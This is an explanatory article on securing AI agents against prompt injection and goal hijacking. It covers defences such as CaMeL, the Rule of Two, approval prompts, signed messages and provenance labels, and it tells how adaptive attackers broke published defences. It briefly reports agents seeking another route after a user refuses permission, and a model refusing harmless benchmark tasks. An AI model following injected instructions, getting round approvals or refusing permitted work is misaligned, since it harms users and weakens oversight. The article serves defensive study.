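If the filter blocks everything it flags, the user loses one harmless email in 100. If a person reviews the alerts instead, they will find nothing wrong 99 times out of 100 and may stop looking carefully. False alarms also make reports of attacks harder to interpret. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 1% of all prompts even if nobody was attacking, so a figure like Check Point's "nearly 1%" means little without knowing that rate for the detector used.

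Checking actions can help because it leaves fewer harmless cases to check. Suppose only one item in 100 leads the agent to send data to an outsider, and these include all the hostile items. An equally accurate filter that checked only those cases would make 10,000 checks and raise 99 real alerts and 99 false ones.

The calculation also assumes that the detection rate stays at 99%, but attackers can try to write text that the filter misses.

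### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

CAISI's experiment with AgentDojo showed that a model can look much safer against old attacks than against new ones. The same can happen with a defence, especially if its developer trained it on attacks similar to those in the test.

Nasr and colleagues tested how much difference this makes. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They took 12 published defences, ten of which they tested against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most had originally reported success rates near zero. For each one, the researchers chose the kind of adaptive attack they thought most likely to work, and most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time. The results for prompt injection were:

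| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to keep instructions and data apart | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Preference training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
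| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text distracts a model from a test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while for each scenario at least one participant succeeded.

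These attackers had some advantages. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, arguing that a defence isn't secure if a few days of computing can break it. Their automated attacks on the classifiers also received the classifier's confidence score after each try, which a real attacker might not see. The people in the competition, however, succeeded with only limited feedback. The tests differed, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

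They see more promise in training that creates new attacks as the model learns. In image recognition, only this kind of training produced meaningful robustness, and only against the types of attack it included. Guo and colleagues' method and GPT-Red both work this way. (Nasr is also one of Guo's co-authors.)

Guo and colleagues then tested their own model against 127 paid participants, who could refine their attacks and earned a bounty for success. The participants succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5 Mini and 11.7% against the trained version. When a second copy of the model checked each response, the rate fell to 7.1%, though this further drop could be due to chance. The training brought a real improvement, but the tasks were of the same kind as those used in training, such as protecting a PIN, so the results don't show how well an agent with tools would resist hijacking.

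Guo and colleagues trained an automated attacker against a fixed copy of the improved model, and its success rate started low but kept rising. The same model had a perfect score on OpenAI's fixed injection test, so that test could no longer detect any remaining weakness.

The experiment also showed that fixed tests can underrate a defence. On these tests, adding a monitor or other safeguards to the trained model helped little and made it less useful, and some additions made it less robust. But the monitor considerably slowed the progress of the attacker that kept learning.

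Human attackers have since targeted Meta SecAlign too, when Dziemian and colleagues tested it and 12 other models in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Success rates there were low (8.5% at most), but they are compatible with the 96% in the table because they count every failed attempt, whereas Nasr and colleagues' automated search kept improving its attacks on the defence.

### Can developers eliminate prompt injection?

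David C of the NCSC doubts that models and filters can be made to resist injected instructions reliably. He argues that marking, training and detection are all attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He advises companies to be wary of claims that a product can "stop" prompt injection, and to consider not using a language model at all where they can't accept the remaining risk.

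OpenAI took a similar view of its browser agent in December 2025, when it wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It compared the problem to online scams, which also persist although people have learned to limit the damage. By March 2026, it was recommending that developers design systems to limit the harm from attacks that succeed. But it also expected a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person would, though it noted that using one wouldn't always be practical or affordable.

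The Decoder calls the comparison with scams misleading. One difference is that people vary, while every copy of a model is nearly the same, so an attacker who finds a trick that works on one copy can use it on millions. The similarity between copies also helps defenders, because a company can protect every copy at once by retraining the model.

The main reason for optimism is that attacks are succeeding less often. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers Opus 5 nearly immune to prompt injection in its own products, and the earlier results for browser agents support a large improvement. These results came after the NCSC and OpenAI made their predictions. They are also harder to dismiss than the claims Nasr and colleagues overturned, because some come from tests in which attackers adapted to their targets.

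Still, a very low success rate doesn't provide a guarantee like the one parameterised queries give against SQL injection. A test covers only the attacks that somebody tried, and Nasr and colleagues point out that even the best test can't prove a defence is robust. The falling rates therefore don't refute David C's claim that language models lack this kind of guarantee, but they show that the remaining risk can become much smaller than his comparison with early SQL injection might suggest.

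How much of that risk is acceptable depends on what the agent can do. One hijack in 500 attempts may be tolerable for an assistant that only writes summaries, but not for one that can empty a bank account. Some companies that sell protection now admit that it will sometimes fail. Mick McNeil, whose company sells banks a system for controlling agents, says "we design on the assumption that one will get through" (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*).

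## How can an agent be built so that a hijack does little harm?

Developers can limit the harm from injected instructions that get past the model and the filters by placing controls outside the model. Ordinary code decides which tools the agent has, where its data can go and which actions need a person's approval. A persuasive email can't change that code, although the code may have bugs and its rules may have gaps.

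### Least privilege and least agency

Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task requires. In *Preventing Agent Goal Hijack in AI Agents*, Velida describes an agent he built to answer questions about his own fitness data. Its tools can only read data. They accept dates in one format, cover at most 365 days and return no more than 50 records at a time. An attacker who hijacked this agent couldn't make it delete anything, because it has no tool for deleting. The agent could still get more than 50 records by requesting one page after another. Read-only access also doesn't stop it from giving its user bad health advice.

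*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving an agent no more access than its user has, and preferably less. Its example is a booking assistant. If the assistant has exactly its user's access, the user can't make it reveal a colleague's calendar, but an instruction hidden in a hotel's description can still make it misuse anything the user can access. A developer can limit the agent's access further by having it choose the tools for a task before it reads any outside material, after which the harness disables the other tools.

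An operating system can enforce such limits even if an attacker controls the agent completely. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tests this with seL4, a small operating-system kernel built around capabilities, the references that Hardy proposed after the compiler incident. The agent runs in a compartment that holds capabilities for only some of AgentDojo's tools. In one comparison, attacks succeeded less often with this restriction than without it. The model saw the same list of tools both times, so the drop must have come from the kernel refusing calls. Another test replaced the model with a script that behaved like an attacker in full control.

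OWASP's principle of "least agency" goes beyond limiting permissions. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains it as giving an agent only the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. For example, two agents might both have permission to pay invoices, but one decides which to pay, while the other pays only those on a list that a person has drawn up. A fake invoice is more dangerous to the first agent.

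### OWASP's recommendations for goal hijacking

Velida quotes OWASP's advice on goal hijacking (ASI01) and tries to apply it to his agent. Some of it concerns filters, and some is general good practice, such as regular attack exercises. The parts that limit damage are:

- Give tools the least privilege, and require human approval for actions that have a high impact or change the agent's goal.
- Lock the developer's instructions, so that changing them needs an administrator and a review.
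- Before a high-impact action, check that it fits what the user asked for, and pause if the goal has shifted unexpectedly.
- Log what the agent does, establish its normal behaviour and raise an alert when it departs from this.

OWASP also suggests that developers consider an "intent capsule", a signed envelope that ties the agent's stated goal and limits to each cycle of its work. Velida calls this an emerging pattern and hasn't built one. A signature can reveal changes to the written goal, but most hijacks leave that goal alone and change what the model does next, so another program would still have to judge whether each action serves the goal. Locking the developer's instructions has the same weakness.

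Velida proposes monitoring that raises an alert if an agent that normally makes one to three tool calls suddenly makes ten or more. That could catch an agent copying a whole database, but not the Arena's email assistant, which needed only one routine call to hide a message.

Companies can also formally satisfy these recommendations without making their agents safer. LatticeFlow's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10* turns the list into checks for systems built on Anthropic's platform for managed agents. One check asks whether the developer's instructions tell each agent to treat outside text as untrusted. A company could pass it by adding a sentence to those instructions, but the sentence protects the user only if the model obeys it. A second check, for a program that validates tool output, always fails because the platform gives developers no way to add one.

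### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and any means of sending data out. Through that content, an attacker can tell the agent to fetch the private data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents the theft.

The combination is easy to create by accident. GitHub's official MCP server had all three in a single tool, which could read bug reports from strangers, open private repositories and publish proposed code changes. An agent can also leak data without email, by loading an image from an attacker's website or by showing the user a clickable link with the data in its address. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such flaws, and says that the vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route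 the data took out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea and widens it. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs to process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or data, and change things or communicate externally shouldn't act without supervision. In Meta's example of an email assistant, the developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no real data, or require a person to check drafts to untrusted recipients. An agent's abilities may also change during a session. For instance, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate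 before it opens internal systems.

The trifecta covers only data theft, not attacks that steal or destroy something else. Bankrbot transferred cryptocurrency without revealing any secret, and an agent can delete files without contacting anyone. The Rule of Two covers both cases, because wallets and file stores are sensitive systems, and transfers and deletions change their state.

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a Meta diagram that labels every pair of properties "Safe". That label is too strong. A stranger's email can make an AB assistant leave an urgent message out of its summary, without the assistant changing or sending anything. Meta counts misinformation in a reply among the "lower consequence" outcomes, but a missed contract deadline could do more harm than a leaked email. A BC assistant that trusts the user's friends is also exposed when a friend forwards a stranger's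 text.

The rule also leaves a gap because it applies only within a single session. If an agent saves a note from a hostile page, a later session can load that note without reading anything from outside. In a multi-agent system, one agent may read the web while another handles payments, so the system has all three properties even though each agent has at most two. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and is not a "finish line".

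Both rules also exclude much of what people want from agents. An assistant that reads strangers' emails, looks up answers in its user's files and replies needs all three abilities on each list. To build it safely, a developer has to control how those abilities combine.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, gives an agent all three abilities but keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It works as follows:

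1. A privileged model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that lists the tool calls to make.
2. Ordinary software runs that program line by line.
3. When a line requires someone to understand outside text, the software calls a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools. It returns a value, such as a date or an address, which the software stores under a name.
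4. The privileged model can refer to the value by its name but never sees it, much as algebra uses x for an unknown number.
5. The software attaches labels to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their labels.
6. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a security policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

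An injected instruction can still fool the quarantined model, but that model can't act.

Suppose a user writes, "Email the budget draft to the address Dana gave in Tuesday's meeting notes." Dana is a colleague, and the notes are on a shared page that outside guests can edit. The privileged model might write this program:

```
notes = read_notes("Tuesday")
address = quarantined_model("Find Dana's email address", notes)
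draft = find_file("budget draft")
send_email(to=address, attachment=draft)
```

The program fixes the number of emails, the file and the order of the steps before anyone has opened the notes. It can't fix the recipient, because the user wants the notes to supply it. The labels have to protect that part. The label on the draft says that only employees may read it, and the policy allows an attachment to go only to people who may read it. An attacker who can edit the notes then has these options:

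| Change to the notes | What happens |
|---|---|
| Add an instruction to forward the whole inbox | Nothing, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model has no tools |
| Replace Dana's address with an outsider's | The policy blocks the email, because an outsider may not read the draft |
| Replace Dana's address with another employee's | The draft goes to the wrong colleague |
| Delete the address | The task fails |

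The third row shows a successful attack, although a much smaller one than stealing the inbox. If the user had also asked for the email to include a summary of the meeting, the attacker could have put false statements in the summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that such text could even contain a new injection aimed at the recipient's assistant.

Choosing the policy is difficult. A rule against any address from an untrusted page would stop the attacker in every row, but it would also block the user's own request, which depends on such an address. If Dana worked for a client, the rule about employees would block a legitimate email. The software could ask the user to confirm the address, but an attacker could then use one that looks right at a glance. CaMeL therefore guarantees that no text in the notes can add a step or send the draft to a forbidden reader only if the software and the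 policy are correct. Whoever writes the policy still has to decide what it should forbid.

### What the separation costs, and its successors

The main drawback is reduced flexibility. *Learning to Inject* (2026), a study of automated attacks, accepts that designs such as CaMeL prevent an injection from redirecting the agent, because the agent commits to its actions before it sees untrusted data, but argues that they give up the adaptability that makes agents useful. A coding agent often can't know its next step until it has read an error message. A request to do whatever a colleague's email asks for is even harder to plan for, because the steps are in the email.

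*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the CaMeL design to several agents. If one agent protects itself with CaMeL but sends its result to another as plain text, the result loses the labels that show which parts came from a stranger. The paper tested three arrangements on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks for each model in each arrangement. Averaged across models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. All the remaining successes relied on labels lost between agents. Multi-CaMeL, a version that sends the labels along with the data, stopped every attack.

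The attacks in that test were weak by current standards, since none of them worked on GPT-5.5 even without a defence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* warns against reading this result as immunity. Multi-CaMeL's design is therefore a stronger argument for it than its score. It was also difficult to measure how much the defence reduces task completion, because Claude Fable 5 refused some harmless tasks in the benchmark. The study reports results with and without those refusals.

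A test can assume that every hijack succeeds, so that its results don't depend on how good the attacks are. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which studies limits on delegated permissions, does this with AgentDojo. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test inserts the attacker's call, as if the attacker had taken over the model. Even without a defence, some of these attacks fail, for example because the agent hasn't yet fetched the data that the attacker wants. In interactive use with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the study's controls reduced the share of tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points.

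Other designs from 2026 follow the same principle under different names. Jing and colleagues group CaMeL with AgentVisor and Parallax, among others, as attempts to separate an agent's "brain" from its "hands". All of them enforce this separation in software rather than through instructions to the model.

### Six patterns and the freedom each gives up

Some agents don't need a system as elaborate as CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, all based on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action. CaMeL is an example of the fifth pattern.

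| Pattern | How it works | Freedom given up | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Responding to anything it finds | Nothing through tool results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside data | Changing course halfway | Alter the contents of a call, such as an email's text |
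| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no; a second step combines the answers | Drawing freely on the documents' text | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles outside text only by name, and a model without tools reads it | Planning around what the text says | Corrupt the second model's output |
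| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Handling cases the program didn't foresee | Alter values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's request from the context before the model writes its answer | Tailoring the answer to the user's wording | Influence the step before the removal |

Map-reduce suits an agent that collects this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A simple version would read every file in one context, so instructions in one hostile file could make the agent send other files to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a hostile file included, but could have done the same by sending a real-looking invoice.

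A fixed plan protects less when its tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An attacker who influences the inputs to those commands could make the assistant find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

Designs that limit the harm from a hijack reduce the usefulness of coding agents the most. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, only a quarantined model reads outside code and documentation. It gives the agent only a list of functions, with names limited to, for instance, 30 characters. This leaves little room for an injection, but it also removes the explanations and examples that programmers depend on.

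"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" concludes that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they run on current kinds of language model, and recommends building agents for particular jobs. Its ten case studies reason from the agents' designs and contain no measurements, so they don't show how much less useful each pattern makes an agent in practice. But the reasoning doesn't depend on any model's resistance to attack, so better attacks on models won't overturn it as they overturned the results of many filters.

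### Sandboxes and outgoing connections

LatticeFlow's version of OWASP's controls calls for running an agent's code in a sandbox without administrator rights, with access only to a working folder and approved network destinations. It also recommends wiping the agent's memory and files between tasks. Meta suggests running a web research agent in a browser that isn't logged in to anything, so that a hijacked agent has no accounts to misuse.

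Developers can also restrict the tools inside a sandbox. The standard command for finding files on many computers can also run a program on each file it finds, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest replacing it with a tool that only searches. Microsoft applies a similar idea to whole agents in Copilot Studio, where a new action takes effect only after someone republishes the agent. A support agent therefore can't add an action that forwards logs to an outsider, even if an injection leads it to try.

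A list of approved destinations would have stopped Keysight's attack, but it helps less when attackers can use an approved site too. A coding agent, for example, usually needs GitHub, where an attacker can read whatever the agent publishes.

Sandboxes have to let results out, and those results can do harm. An agent that analyses a company's database in a sandbox can't damage the live system, but it can still put confidential figures in a chart. A hijacked coding agent can write a harmful web request into the program it is working on, and the request later runs on a developer's own machine. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a person reviewing the agent's actions could easily miss the request.

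### When a person has to approve

Most of these designs leave some actions for a person to approve. The simplest way is to tell the model to ask first, which sometimes helps. In the experiments for *Learning to Inject*, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for clarification before acting so consistently that it disrupted the attacks. But a hijacked model may act without asking. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) therefore argues that the approval requirement has to be enforced outside the model. It applies an old business rule that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. The rule fails if agents can pass approvals to one another, so a second agent's consent may add little.

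The approval request also needs a channel that the model can't write to. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a finance assistant that calls a supplier payment safe because it has "verified" the company's policy requirements. An attacker has influenced that verification through the assistant's memory. The finance worker is free to refuse, but relies on the hijacked assistant's information and approves a fraudulent payment.

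An approval request should show the actual recipient, account and amount, which the harness should take from the tool call it is about to make. LatticeFlow's controls specify a plain-language risk summary that the model didn't generate. Auth0's *How to fix five critical AI agent security risks* recommends sending the request through a separate channel, using the Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication standard. Auth0 sells a product that does this. The approval should also apply to one exact action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that the action an agent carries out can differ from the one its user approved.

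Even a truthful approval request may omit information the reviewer needs, which *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* explains may lie in earlier steps. An email to a colleague looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that a stranger's web page supplied its contents. Many requests reveal even less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

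*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them (36%). In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make the effect clear. In one case, the agent asked for permission to run a setup script, which looks routine but allows whatever code the script contains. Because the reports cover only problems, they don't show how many bad actions the prompts prevented.

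*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people who keep clicking "approve" may be acting from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver, and don't necessarily trust the agent. A product that takes past approvals as a reason to stop asking could therefore remove a safeguard the user still wants. The study also notes that agents are designed to look for another route when a user refuses permission, so refusing one command may not prevent the result.

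Asking a person to approve more actions can make an agent less safe, because a tired reviewer misses more hostile ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two guards, programs that decide which of an agent's actions to show to a person. One sends five approval requests and the other sends hundreds. Suppose, using invented percentages, that the first guard flags 70% of hostile actions and an attentive reviewer rejects 90% of those. Together they stop 63% of hostile actions. If the second guard flags every hostile action but its tired reviewer rejects only 20%, they stop only 20%.

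Developers have tried several ways to ask users for approval less often. Some agents ask the user to approve a whole plan, which works best when the plan can't change afterwards. Others let software decide. Anthropic introduced an "auto mode" for its coding agent Claude Code partly to reduce approval fatigue, and has made it the default on several paid plans, according to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. But automated review has the same uncertainty as filters. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which such systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their permissions. It also cites Michael and Roesner's review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, in which they found that users often have to choose between constant prompts and automated decisions they can't inspect.

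*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who use coding agents, proposes letting an agent take low-risk actions automatically, requiring approval for risky ones, and blocking certain others entirely. It also recommends checkpoints, so that users can undo a mistake they didn't catch in time. Nobody has yet tested whether these proposals lead to better decisions. Checkpoints can restore a deleted file, but they can't recall an email or recover a stolen password, so approval matters most for actions that send something out.

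## How can messages and delegation between agents be secured?

When agents pass work to one another, the receiving agent needs to check who sent a request, whether the sender is allowed to make it, and where the facts in it came from. Each check relies on different mechanisms, so a request can pass several of them and still be an attack.

Suppose an office manager asks a purchasing assistant to buy 40 headsets for no more than $2,000. The assistant delegates the search to a sourcing agent, which finds a supplier charging $1,900 and tells a payment agent whom to pay. But a web page the sourcing agent reads contains an injected instruction, and the agent follows it, giving the payment agent the attacker's account number instead of the supplier's.

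### Connections, agent cards and messages

In an ordinary HTTPS connection, only the server proves its identity with a certificate. With mutual authentication, the client does too. The payment agent can then verify that it is connected to the real sourcing agent, and nobody listening on the network can read or change the order. This protection ends wherever a gateway or broker decrypts the traffic.

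A signed agent card protects an earlier step, when a client decides which agent to contact and at what address. The publisher converts the card to a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and signs it with a private key. The client checks the signature with the matching public key. It can do this even if a registry has passed the card on, whereas an encrypted connection identifies only the server that delivered the card.

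A valid signature is of little use if the client doesn't know whose key made it. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* lists decisions that the operator still has to make, such as which signers to accept, how to get their keys and what to do when a signer revokes one. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme for signing tools, called ETDI, in which a provider signs each version of a tool's definition together with the permissions the tool needs.

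Developers can also have agents sign individual messages. The sender signs the text together with the recipient's name, the time and a nonce, the single-use number described earlier. The receiver rejects the message if the signature doesn't match, the message is too old or the nonce has appeared before. It has to check and record the nonce in one indivisible step, or it could accept two copies that arrive together, as happened with payment tokens in Louck's tests. Unlike an encrypted connection, a signature stays intact when the message passes through a gateway.

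In the headset purchase, the message passes all these checks because the sourcing agent wrote it, signed it with its own key and sent it once. Palo Alto Networks recommends signed cards against impersonation, but warns that they don't prevent an attacker from subverting a trusted agent.

### Tokens that limit the task

A token can limit what the sourcing agent may ask for, even when its identity is genuine. OAuth, the usual standard for this, lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. The application receives a token and presents it with each request.

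According to *AI Identity* (2026), using OAuth for agents without adapting it leads to one of two problems. Either the agent presents the user's own token, so the receiving service can't tell the agent from the user, or the agent holds a permanent key with broad permissions. An "on-behalf-of" token avoids both problems. The agent sends its own credential and the user's token to an authorisation server, which returns a new token that names the user and the agent in separate fields so that the service can check each of them.

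Many tokens work for whoever holds them, so a thief can use a stolen one until it expires. A short lifetime reduces this risk. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) also ties each token to one agent's private key, so a thief would need the key as well.

For the headsets, the token could authorize the sourcing agent to order headsets for this office manager, today, for up to $2,000. If the attacker tries to take $9,000, the payment service refuses, regardless of the models' output. But the $1,900 payment to the attacker's account is within the limit and goes through. Five such payments would also go through if the service compared each one with the limit separately. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a system that issues a single-use credential only after reserving the amount against both a per-payment limit and a running total.

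The same work describes how AP2, Google's payment protocol, uses a hash to tie the user's signed authorisation to the contents of a transaction. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the contents changes, so it would expose an attacker who replaced the payee after the user signed. But the hijacked sourcing agent supplies the payee before anyone signs, so the hash would be computed from contents that already include the attacker's account number and would not reveal the substitution.

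General-purpose protocols offer less detailed control. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* finds that MCP's authorisation rules and A2A standardise only broad permissions. A token under either protocol might allow payments in general, and the company would have to add its own rule restricting them to headsets and $2,000.

### Records that carry the user's intent

A chain of agents needs a further rule, that no agent can pass on more authority than it received. Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, enforces this with a central service that signs every delegation. If Sᵢ is the set of actions that agent i may take, the service signs the next delegation only if

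Sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Sᵢ

Each delegation token also contains a hash of the one before it, so an investigator can trace any action back to the person who started the chain. (Another system called SentinelAgent, from 2025, looks for unusual patterns in agents' messages and is unrelated.)

The service makes three checks. Before an agent delegates a subtask, a small language model judges whether it contradicts the user's original goal. When the agent acts, a program compares each call with a list of permitted ones. Afterwards, another program checks whether the output is of a permitted type. In one of Patil's examples, an agent with access to benefit records tries to send data outside, and the second check blocks the call. The agent then makes a permitted query but produces a demographic profile, which the output check blocks.

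Patil tested the system on 516 scenarios, of which 150 were attacks. It stopped every attack and blocked nothing legitimate. However, Patil designed both the defence and the benchmark, and built each category of attack so that at least one of the checks could catch it. The two checks on calls and outputs stopped all 150 attacks even without the intent check. In a separate test with carefully reworded requests, the intent check alone caught only 3 of 23.

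Patil's system wouldn't reliably protect the headset purchase. Paying a supplier is a permitted call, a payment receipt is a permitted output, and the request matches the user's goal. Patil acknowledges that an attack passing all three checks would succeed.

Goswami's Agentic JWT ties an agent's authority to a particular step in an approved workflow. It extends the JSON Web Token (JWT), a common format for signed tokens. A company registers the workflows its agents may follow, along with a checksum for each agent calculated from its prompt, tools and settings. When an agent needs to call a service, a small library recalculates the checksum and requests a token for the current step. The agent gets no token if it has been altered or tries to skip to another step.

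This makes it harder for one agent to use another's permissions. But most prompts have gaps that the harness fills with user input or tool results, and Goswami says these legitimate changes are hard to tell apart from prompt injection. The design includes a method for distinguishing them, but it still needs testing in a range of real situations. Companies must also re-register an agent whenever its prompt or tools change. Goswami's prototype, a group of agents that patches software, blocked every attack request, but Goswami leaves the full results to a later publication.

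*Bounded Agents* handles intent more simply, by having the person or program that starts a session declare the task in advance, including which resources and types of action it allows. This declaration can remove permissions but never add any, and no model writes or revises it during the session. An injected instruction therefore can't widen the declaration, though it can still make the agent misuse whatever the declaration allows.

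Some designs only keep records. *HDP* (2026) describes a signed history of how a person's authorisation passed from agent to agent, and leaves other software to enforce permissions. Such a history would help the office manager's company find out how the money was lost, but it wouldn't stop the payment.

### Provenance labels

The problem with the account number in the headset purchase is its source, which a provenance label can record. When the sourcing agent reads a web page, its harness labels the content as coming from the open web, and the label stays with the account number in the order. The payment agent's harness can require that a new payee from the web match the company's supplier records or be confirmed by a person. The attacker's account isn't in those records, so the payment stops.

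Software, rather than the model, has to attach labels and keep them with the data, since a hijacked model could describe the attacker's number as its own finding. CaMeL does this within one agent, and Multi-CaMeL does it between several.

A cautious harness gives the "web" label to everything an agent writes after it has read a web page, because it can't trace which words the page influenced. This is safe but can produce many false alarms, because the details of a genuine new supplier also usually come from outside the company. A harness that applied labels more selectively would raise fewer alarms, but could fail to label an account number from the page when the model rewrites it as part of a sentence.

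The payment agent also has to trust the software that applied the label. If an attacker has hijacked only the sourcing agent's model, the agent's harness will still label the number correctly, but an attacker who controls the whole machine could attach a false label and sign it. This matters most when the two agents belong to different companies, since neither can inspect the other's software. Yang and colleagues conclude that such controls are strongest when all the relevant data passes through software that enforces them. They say reworded text, hidden channels and side effects that bypass this software are harder to control.

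### Keeping a conversation on its task

A receiving agent can also check whether a conversation still concerns the task that started it. Palo Alto Networks recommends this as a defense against session smuggling, in which a malicious agent makes its own requests during a genuine exchange. The client agent first records the purpose of the user's request in what the company calls a task anchor. It then compares each incoming message with that anchor and ends the session if the other agent goes off task.

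This check would have a good chance of catching the demonstration in which a request for market news led to a purchase of shares. It would be much less likely to catch the false account number, because the conversation is about paying for headsets. Palo Alto Networks hasn't published a success rate for the method.

Such comparisons also cannot detect a harmful purpose that the wording of a subtask does not reveal. Patil wrote eight subtasks that each had an innocent and a harmful reading. For example, an agent might compile outreach data about veterans for partner organisations, either to support them or to sell the data to insurers. The wording is the same in both cases, and an ordinary language-comparison model found no contradiction with the original goal in any of the eight. To tell the cases apart, a checker would need to know what happens to the data next.

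### A test of four defences together

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested several of these defences in one system. They built six agents to analyse companies' financial filings: an orchestrator and five others for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They tried 14 types of attack, with 50 attack texts for each. The attacker could influence what the agents read but didn't control any of them. An attack counted as successful if it made an agent act outside its permitted role.

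The four defences were:

- Signatures on messages, with a record of which agents contributed to each one.
- Filters at every agent that look for instructions, unexpected formats and excessive length.
- Limits on each agent's tools, which the infrastructure enforces.
- A monitor that looks for unusual patterns in the messages.

The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, according to how they reached or affected the system.

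| Defence | User input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Control of the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool limits | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Message monitor | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The 31.2% is an average over all 14 types of attack. The same average for the combined defences is 3.2%, so the published 4.2% makes them look slightly less effective than the paper's table does.

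The 2.8% figure for signed messages is more puzzling. Paul and Nandy explain that injected instructions "cannot forge valid signatures". But a hijacked agent signs its own messages, as the sourcing agent did, so it doesn't need to forge a signature. Paul and Nandy also credit signatures with stopping only three of the four types of attack on messages. The fourth, in which an agent floods another with text, succeeded 28% of the time without a defence. If signatures had stopped the other three completely and had no effect on this one, the average would have been 7%. The filters, by contrast, did worse than expected. They enforce a length limit meant to stop flooding, yet the success rate for attacks on messages stayed at 31%.

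The attacks were only partly adaptive. Paul and Nandy revised texts that failed in early rounds until the texts got past the warnings in the agents' prompts. They then used a fixed set of 50 texts per type, and don't describe developing new ones against the four defences. They acknowledge that adaptive attackers might do better, and CAISI's AgentDojo experiment showed how large that difference can be. The models tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) are also from 2024. The results are good evidence that the defences stop different attacks and work better together, but the 4.2% is a poor estimate of the risk from a skilled attacker.

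The defences slowed a 15-message workflow only slightly, by about 0.2 seconds (4.7%). False alarms could be a bigger problem, because the instruction filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. If that rate applied independently to each of the 15 messages, about 30% of normal workflows would have at least one false alarm.

### Choosing which messages to monitor

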